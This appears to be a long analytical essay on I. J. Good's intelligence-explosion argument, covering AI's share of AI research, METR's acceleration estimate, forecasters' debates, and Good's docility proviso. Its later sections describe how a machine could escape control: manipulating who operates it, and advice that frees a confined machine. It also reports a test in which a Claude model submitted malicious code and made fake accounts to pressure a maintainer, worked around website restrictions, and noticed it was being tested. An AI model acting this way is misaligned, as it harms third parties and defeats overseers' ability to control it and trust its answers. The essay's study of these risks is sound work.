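The gains on narrow tasks have since become much larger. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not imply that real training runs would go 52 times as fast.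 The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to research an open question, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. That failure is a small example of why experiment size matters so much to Whitfill and Wu's result.

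### How much of the work AI does

AI companies have published far more about the amount of work AI does than about its effect on progress. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Human review of the extra code also became a new bottleneck.

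Code is only part of research, so Anthropic tried to measure the rest in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July 2026 records, including internal messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

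By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. The rise is too large to be mainly measurement error, but a model of the same kind did the grading, and the index doesn't show whether the tasks AI leads are the most important ones.

OpenAI's figures are similar. By mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research work, but before June they had worked less than the people did. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson calculates the recent trend from this spending. By November the highest bills had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

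These amounts measure inputs. If a researcher starts ten agents and throws away nine of the results, the agent-days rise tenfold but the useful work doesn't. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures. Some of its other data better show what the agents can do. Between January and August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI still concluded that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, because it defines an intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

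Better judgment in AI models would remove the largest remaining need for people in AI research. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models' judgment was improving, but it wasn't yet better than a researcher's in general.

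### Whether research goes faster

AI could do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% as slowly as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The part that hasn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be higher, but the share alone isn't enough to calculate it.

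One way to estimate AI's effect on AI research is to ask the researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people judge their own speed badly.

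A better method is to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR took no payment except free use of Claude, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

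Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, on which AI does best.

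Even a reliable doubling wouldn't show that AI had caused it. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index had nearly doubled once before, around April 2024, when AI still did very little of the research. That change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so METR had to consider other causes this time. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster pace began.

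Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason, that the material could help other developers, is plausible. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important question.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had been cautious in public. Its August risk report said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

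*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall rate of AI progress. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

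Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra ends with a rough figure of 10 times as much labour, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since Cotra chose the simplest model available and the staff may be wrong about their own speed, as METR's programmers were.

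Cotra's calculation also bears on the bottleneck. If σ were close to zero, no amount of extra labour could have tripled the pace of discovery with the same computers, so METR's result is some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second model, at least for now. It isn't conclusive, because AI may have helped by getting more out of each experiment, for instance by making code run faster.

### Whether each gain produces a larger one

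A company that doubles its pace from one year's progress per year to two has sped up once. A runaway requires the faster progress to produce AI that raises the pace again, to three or four, quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

Recent estimates of the pace have risen, but they don't show that the pace itself rose between September and November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then about 1.7 from a later report on a Haiku model, then METR's 1.9. Each is an estimate of the average pace over much the same period, with a few more models included each time. All three are compatible with METR's confidence interval for a single, constant speed-up.

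Research gets harder as it advances, so sustaining a faster pace requires effort to grow faster too. Suppose research effort used to double every year, just enough to keep progress steady. If methods now improve three times as fast, effort has to double every four months, or three times a year. Hiring supplies one of those doublings, so AI has to supply the other two. AI's contribution can thus quadruple every year without any further acceleration in progress. OpenAI's rising use of agents is consistent with both runaway acceleration and a steady, faster pace.

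Another doubling of the pace would not prove that r is above 1 either. Anthropic's people still lead or share most of the work, so the company can go faster by handing more of it to AI. By Amdahl's law, if AI did half the work in no time, the whole process would go twice as fast, and if it did 99%, a hundred times as fast. On a graph, that would look like the start of an explosion. But it would happen even if ideas were getting harder to find too quickly for a runaway, and it would end when there was nothing left to hand over. From then on, r would determine whether progress kept accelerating. Conversely, r could already be well above 1 and have little effect while people remained the slowest part of the process.

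METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding carries some weight because METR's staff saw the internal data. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, and a bottleneck may not be obvious until progress reaches it. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck only after Claude started writing so much of it. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

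The forecasting record is a reason to take the possibility seriously. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team didn't expect to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who study this question closely underestimated how soon the first speed-up would come, although that is only weak evidence of whether others will follow.

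### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in November about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

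Patel's main argument compares AI research with mathematics. Ord had objected that AI was learning to prove theorems but showed very little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, so the missing ability matters a great deal to them, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. If so, AI research may depend less than mathematics does on the judgment that models lack.

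Patel gives the transformer as an example. Before 2017 many researchers knew that "attention", a way for a network to draw on the relevant parts of a text, made training easier to run in parallel. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining what they already knew. Models are good at trying such combinations and don't get bored. Anthropic similarly says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

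This is a strong argument against the view that AI research has to wait for machines that are exceptionally good at asking questions. It is weaker when experiments need a lot of time and hardware. A model can try a huge number of ideas on one mathematical problem because a computer can check a step in a proof almost at once. It can try far fewer ways to train a leading model, since each full-scale test takes weeks and a great many chips. Hindsight also makes the transformer look easier to find than it was. In 2015 many other combinations must have looked just as promising, and researchers would have had to test them too.

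Patel answered critics two weeks later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI at work every day, had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed with much of this, and had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful in ordinary jobs because they lack some basic abilities to learn. Patel's new forecast depends on AI research being an exception, because models can become good at it before they can replace most office workers. This is close to Good's 1959 version of the argument, in which the first machine only had to be good enough at designing machines.

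Erdil, one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's estimates of r, still expects a longer wait. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu thought AGI would take another three decades. By the debate of 27 November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other speaker, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%.

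The two forecasters thought this a fairly small disagreement, and for policy it is, because even a 20% chance of an explosion justifies preparing for one, and both wanted governments to have a plan. The disagreement matters more for judging the recursion assumption. Good called the explosion unquestionable, while Erdil, after seeing AI write most of the code at a leading developer, gave it a 20% chance of happening before 2029.

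For 2027, Erdil predicts robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam, while Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence.

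## "The last invention that man need ever make": need, docility and Good's change of mind

If superintelligence arrives in 2027, as Kokotajlo predicts, it would soon test Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make. Many who repeat the claim leave out his condition that the machine be docile, or turn the claim into a prediction that people will stop inventing. By 1998, according to an unpublished note, Good no longer thought people could prevent machines from taking over.

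### What "need" means

The claim could mean any of three things:

- People will stop inventing.
- People could stop inventing and lose nothing by it.
- Machines will make every later invention.

Good wrote "need", so he meant that people could stop inventing. In his introduction, he came closest to saying that machines will invent everything when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines. But that leaves out medicines, recipes and games.

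Retellings often change the word "need". *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, says Good described the last invention that mankind "will ever make". It also says he wrote the paper for *New Scientist*, though his 1965 article there was about the board game Go.

Chess shows why the difference matters. Nobody has needed a human player to find the best move since computers overtook the world champion, but people still play, and the website Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025. A forecast in 1997 that people would no longer be needed to find good moves would have been right, though early, but it would have been wrong to predict that they would stop playing.

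It would have been early because a person could still help a machine that was better than any person. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

Good had seen the value of such partnerships. He recalled that the mathematician Max Newman suggested in 1946 that mathematicians might use a computer as "rough paper", and Good thought chess players could already do the same. He also expected the human share to shrink, because much of what takes imagination for an amateur is routine for a master. But he defined the machine by comparison with a person working alone. People can stop inventing without loss only when their help no longer improves the machine's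 work, which is a harder test to meet.

People play chess for its own sake, but they usually want an invention for what it does. A patient wants a drug that works and seldom cares who designed it. If machines became much better at designing drugs, some people would probably still do it out of curiosity, but few companies would pay them.

People might also remain useful if machine time were scarce. If machines made 990 useful inventions a year and people made 10, losing the human ones would cut the total by 1%. Good's claim would then be slightly false but close enough for most purposes. The intelligence explosion would make machine time plentiful, which may be why, in his conclusions, he gave it as the reason for the last-invention claim.

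### What the claim needs besides intelligence

A design becomes a working invention only after somebody builds it and finds that it does what the designer intended. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a biological target and a molecule for treating a fatal lung disease. Doctors gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks and published the results in 2025. Larger trials are needed to be sure that the drug works. A far cleverer designer might produce fewer failed candidates, but unless it could reliably predict the side effects of taking a drug for five years, it would have to wait five years to observe them.

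This weakens the claim less than it seems to. Doctors who run a drug trial do necessary work, but they don't invent the drug. People could likewise do the machine's physical work and still have no need to invent anything. A test that required people to come up with new ideas of their own would refute Good, but a machine that surpassed people at everything would presumably design the tests too.

People must also be able to use what the machine invents. Solomonoff, who worried about a century of inventions arriving in one year, gave nuclear energy as an example of how badly people can handle even a technology that arrives slowly. He judged that nuclear weapons had achieved neither military goals nor security, and that American nuclear power had cost much more than expected. People had had forty years to think about nuclear energy, and at a hundred times the pace they would have had less than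 five months.

New inventions can also create a need for more. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* quotes a 1962 chapter in which Good expected intelligent machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. He thought the machines would have to make political and economic suggestions "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence". The last-invention claim therefore holds only if machines solve social as well as technical problems, at least as fast as they create them.

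Some of these problems have no purely technical answer, so even if machines did all the inventing, people would still have to decide what the inventions were for. Solomonoff pointed out that a published forecast can make itself true. If a trusted machine announces that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it announces that the bank is safe, the bank survives. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Solomonoff proposed giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for such cases or having a person choose which forecast to publish. He also warned that people might feed a machine selected data to get the answer they wanted, or bias a question without noticing.

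### Who does the inventing now

Recent AI discoveries give a rough idea of how the work divides before an ultraintelligent machine exists.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Earlier ideas or guidance | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859 | Alpöge guided Claude's search | Lean and independent mathematicians |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Mathematicians and physicists | Earlier human work on the theory | Lean and five outside experts |
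| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Topologists | Methods that included Morrison's lasagna modules | Lean, for one counterexample |
| AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's code | Google's engineers | The existing code | Automatic tests |

People chose the problem in every case, so these successes don't show machines doing an inventor's whole job. But the fact that people chose is only weak evidence that machines can't choose well, because companies have a good reason to aim at famous problems, whose solutions everyone will notice. Machines have taken over more of the checking, although the Yang–Mills committee still had to make sure that OpenAI had proved the right theorem.

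The committee's complaint about credit matters here because when a company leaves out the human work behind a proof, readers will think the machine did more by itself than it did and overestimate how close people are to being unnecessary. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and nobody denies that they make discoveries. Good's claim is about inventions after the ultraintelligent machine, and a machine can go on using old human ideas without needing new ones.

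Patent law still requires a human inventor. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. An American appeals court ruled against him in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court did so in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves one. The US patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person can patent an invention made with AI if they conceived it, meaning that they had a definite idea of the complete, working invention.

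Someone who asks a machine for a better battery and receives a finished design has arguably conceived nothing, so under these rules nobody could patent it. If machines made every invention, the number of valid new patents would fall to zero. But applicants would have a strong reason to exaggerate their own part, so patent records are unlikely to show when people are no longer needed to invent things.

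### The docility proviso

All this assumes that the machine is, in Good's words, "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat says that writers who quote the paragraph almost always leave out this condition. He also says the condition shows that Good did not believe people would know how to control the machine by themselves.

The condition is odd because people would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. They would hardly need to worry about controlling a docile machine, though its instructions would be honest. If the machine weren't docile, it could give false instructions that looked equally good, and it would be far better than people at making them convincing.

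Good's own statistics show the difficulty. Bayes's theorem gives

odds after = odds before × (chance of a convincing plan if docile ÷ chance of a convincing plan if not).

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the machine is docile, and that it would produce a convincing plan 90% of the time whether or not it is docile. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so seeing the plan should leave their estimate at 50%. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence, and here it is zero. People learn something only from a test that the two kinds of machine pass at different rates. If a docile machine passes 90% of the time and the other kind 30%, the ratio is 3, and a pass raises the chance from 50% to 75%. People would find such a test hard to design, since a machine cleverer than they are may recognise it.

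The condition is less circular if people control the machine at first and want to go on doing so as it improves, as Good's word "keep" suggests. The first machine might be honest because its designers trained it well, and might then help them design safeguards for its successors. This plan makes sense, and people can check some of the machine's advice, for instance by having a computer verify a proof that a program stays within its limits.

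But the plan has to work many times in a row. At 10% per improvement, a hundredfold gain takes about 48 improvements. If each new machine has a 99% chance of being as docile as the last, and the chances are independent, the chance that docility survives all 48 is

0.99⁴⁸ = 0.62.

To make that 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. This crudely assumes that the steps are independent. Machines might get better at passing docility on, or one hidden fault might affect the whole series. Still, the calculation shows that a docile first machine isn't enough. A faster explosion would also give people less time to check each step.

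### Turning off the power

The obvious safeguard is an off switch. In 1951 Turing imagined people keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought they would still feel "greatly humbled", according to Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*

Good explained in 1970 why this might fail, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. The machine could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' motivation, if possible, "just as we should with politicians".

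In this story the machine starts by giving advice, and it never breaks anything. Each early recommendation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only that one. The story needs people to have given the machine a say in who runs it, which a cautious government could forbid. But a government that refused good advice would give up much of the machine's value.

A writer named Cade had described this dilemma in 1966. According to lukeprog, Cade argued that limiting a machine's information would make its political and economic advice worse, while removing the limits would surrender control of the nation to it. Some country would eventually remove the limits, because any country that did so would soon dominate the others.

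In 1993 Vinge made a similar objection to locking the machine up. If it thinks a million times faster than the people confining it, one minute for them gives it the equivalent of nearly two years to work on its next reply. Vinge thought it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. A switch or a locked room may hold a machine for a while, but neither determines what it would do if it got out.

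### Asking the machine about ethics

In his IBM lecture, Good had said that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. Over twenty years later, he doubted that people could say exactly what that aim should be. He wrote in 1982 that philosophers had worked on the problems for 2,500 years and were nowhere near solving them. One approach that "cannot be ruled out", as lukeprog quotes him, was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them.

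This has the same weakness as asking the machine how to control it, and checking is even harder. Lean can check a machine's mathematical proof, but no program can check its answer about ethics. People would have to judge the machine's arguments, and a machine that far surpassed them could probably argue well for almost anything. Its values would also affect its answer. Still, Good offered the idea only as a possibility, and a modest version seems sensible. People already learn from philosophers they disagree with, and could use a machine's arguments in the same way, provided they didn't first hand power to the machine.

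### How docile are present models?

No model of 2026 was ultraintelligent, but evaluators found models acting against their instructions or their developers' intentions. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the situation, the model attacked no less often if it was told that the target was a real person who had no part in the test.

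When asked separately about such attacks, the model often answered that they would be harmful. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. This matters because Good's proviso relies on a machine's answers. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and noted that the test had run with internet access and without protections against cyberattacks. The same month, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

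In these incidents, the models were mostly pursuing tasks that people had given them, and ignored limits that got in the way. The incidents don't show a machine trying to take control. But Good's machine would have to respect such limits when nobody could easily catch it, and developers can't yet make far weaker models do so reliably.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good opened the 1965 paper with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He did not argue for this claim there, but went straight on to discuss the brain. A few pages later he allowed for the opposite possibility, that the human race might become redundant.

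Barrat suggests that Good was thinking of the Cold War and hoped a machine would save people again, as codebreaking machines had helped to do at Bletchley Park. The Cuban missile crisis could plausibly have influenced him, since it came in the same month as the first of the talks on which the paper was based. Barrat also mentions President Kennedy's assassination, but that happened seven months after Good finished his first draft.

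By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In an autobiographical note, he said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought that, because of international competition, they could not prevent the machines from taking over.

Every account of Good's change of mind depends on Leslie Pendleton, his assistant of many years, and Barrat. In 1998 Good won the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award, and the society asked him for a biography. He sent one, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Pendleton kept a copy. After Good's death, she told Barrat, who was visiting Virginia to research a book, that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She found the copy among his papers, and Barrat published the relevant passage in *Our Final Invention* in 2013.

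The IEEE Computer Society's own biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, includes some of his more cheerful predictions but not this remark. Virginia Tech holds 14 boxes of his papers, dating from 1925 to 2004, which would be the natural place to look for the original. The university also reissued the opening of the 1965 paper in 2005, when Good was 88, with the "survival" sentence unchanged. People don't usually correct reprints, so this is hardly evidence that he had changed his mind back.

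Barrat makes small mistakes elsewhere, such as putting Good's birth a year too early and placing him in Hut 18 instead of Hut 8. But he was quoting from a document he had in his hands, which he got from the person who had looked after Good's paperwork for decades. The passage also sounds like Good, who enjoyed referring to himself in the third person. It is probably genuine, though a second copy would settle the matter.

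Good's change of mind was smaller than Barrat suggests when he calls the note a U-turn. Barrat had previously grouped Good with the optimists, but Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race in 1959, and in 1970 he considered what would follow if it happened. In a passage lukeprog quotes, he wrote that machines without consciousness would leave a "zombie world". He gave such a world a value of zero and thought it preferable to societies where most people live in misery and a few in luxury, whose value he judged to be negative. That compares extinction only with some of the worst ways people have lived, but it shows that he hadn't overlooked the danger.

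He changed his mind about which outcome was more likely. The end of the Cold War may have been part of the reason, since the note describes the "survival" sentence as his words from the Cold War. If people have a 30% chance of destroying themselves without the machine, and the machine removes that danger but has a 10% chance of destroying them, they should build it. If the danger without it falls to 5%, they shouldn't, even though the machine is no more dangerous than before.

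The reason Good gave, however, was competition between countries. He had been more hopeful about them in a 1970 paper, where he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

In 1965 Good made the machine's docility a condition of his claim, but in 1998 he worried about the people building it. A country that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to skip the tests that would show whether its own machine is docile. If it skips them and the machine takes over, people may well stop inventing even if they still need to.
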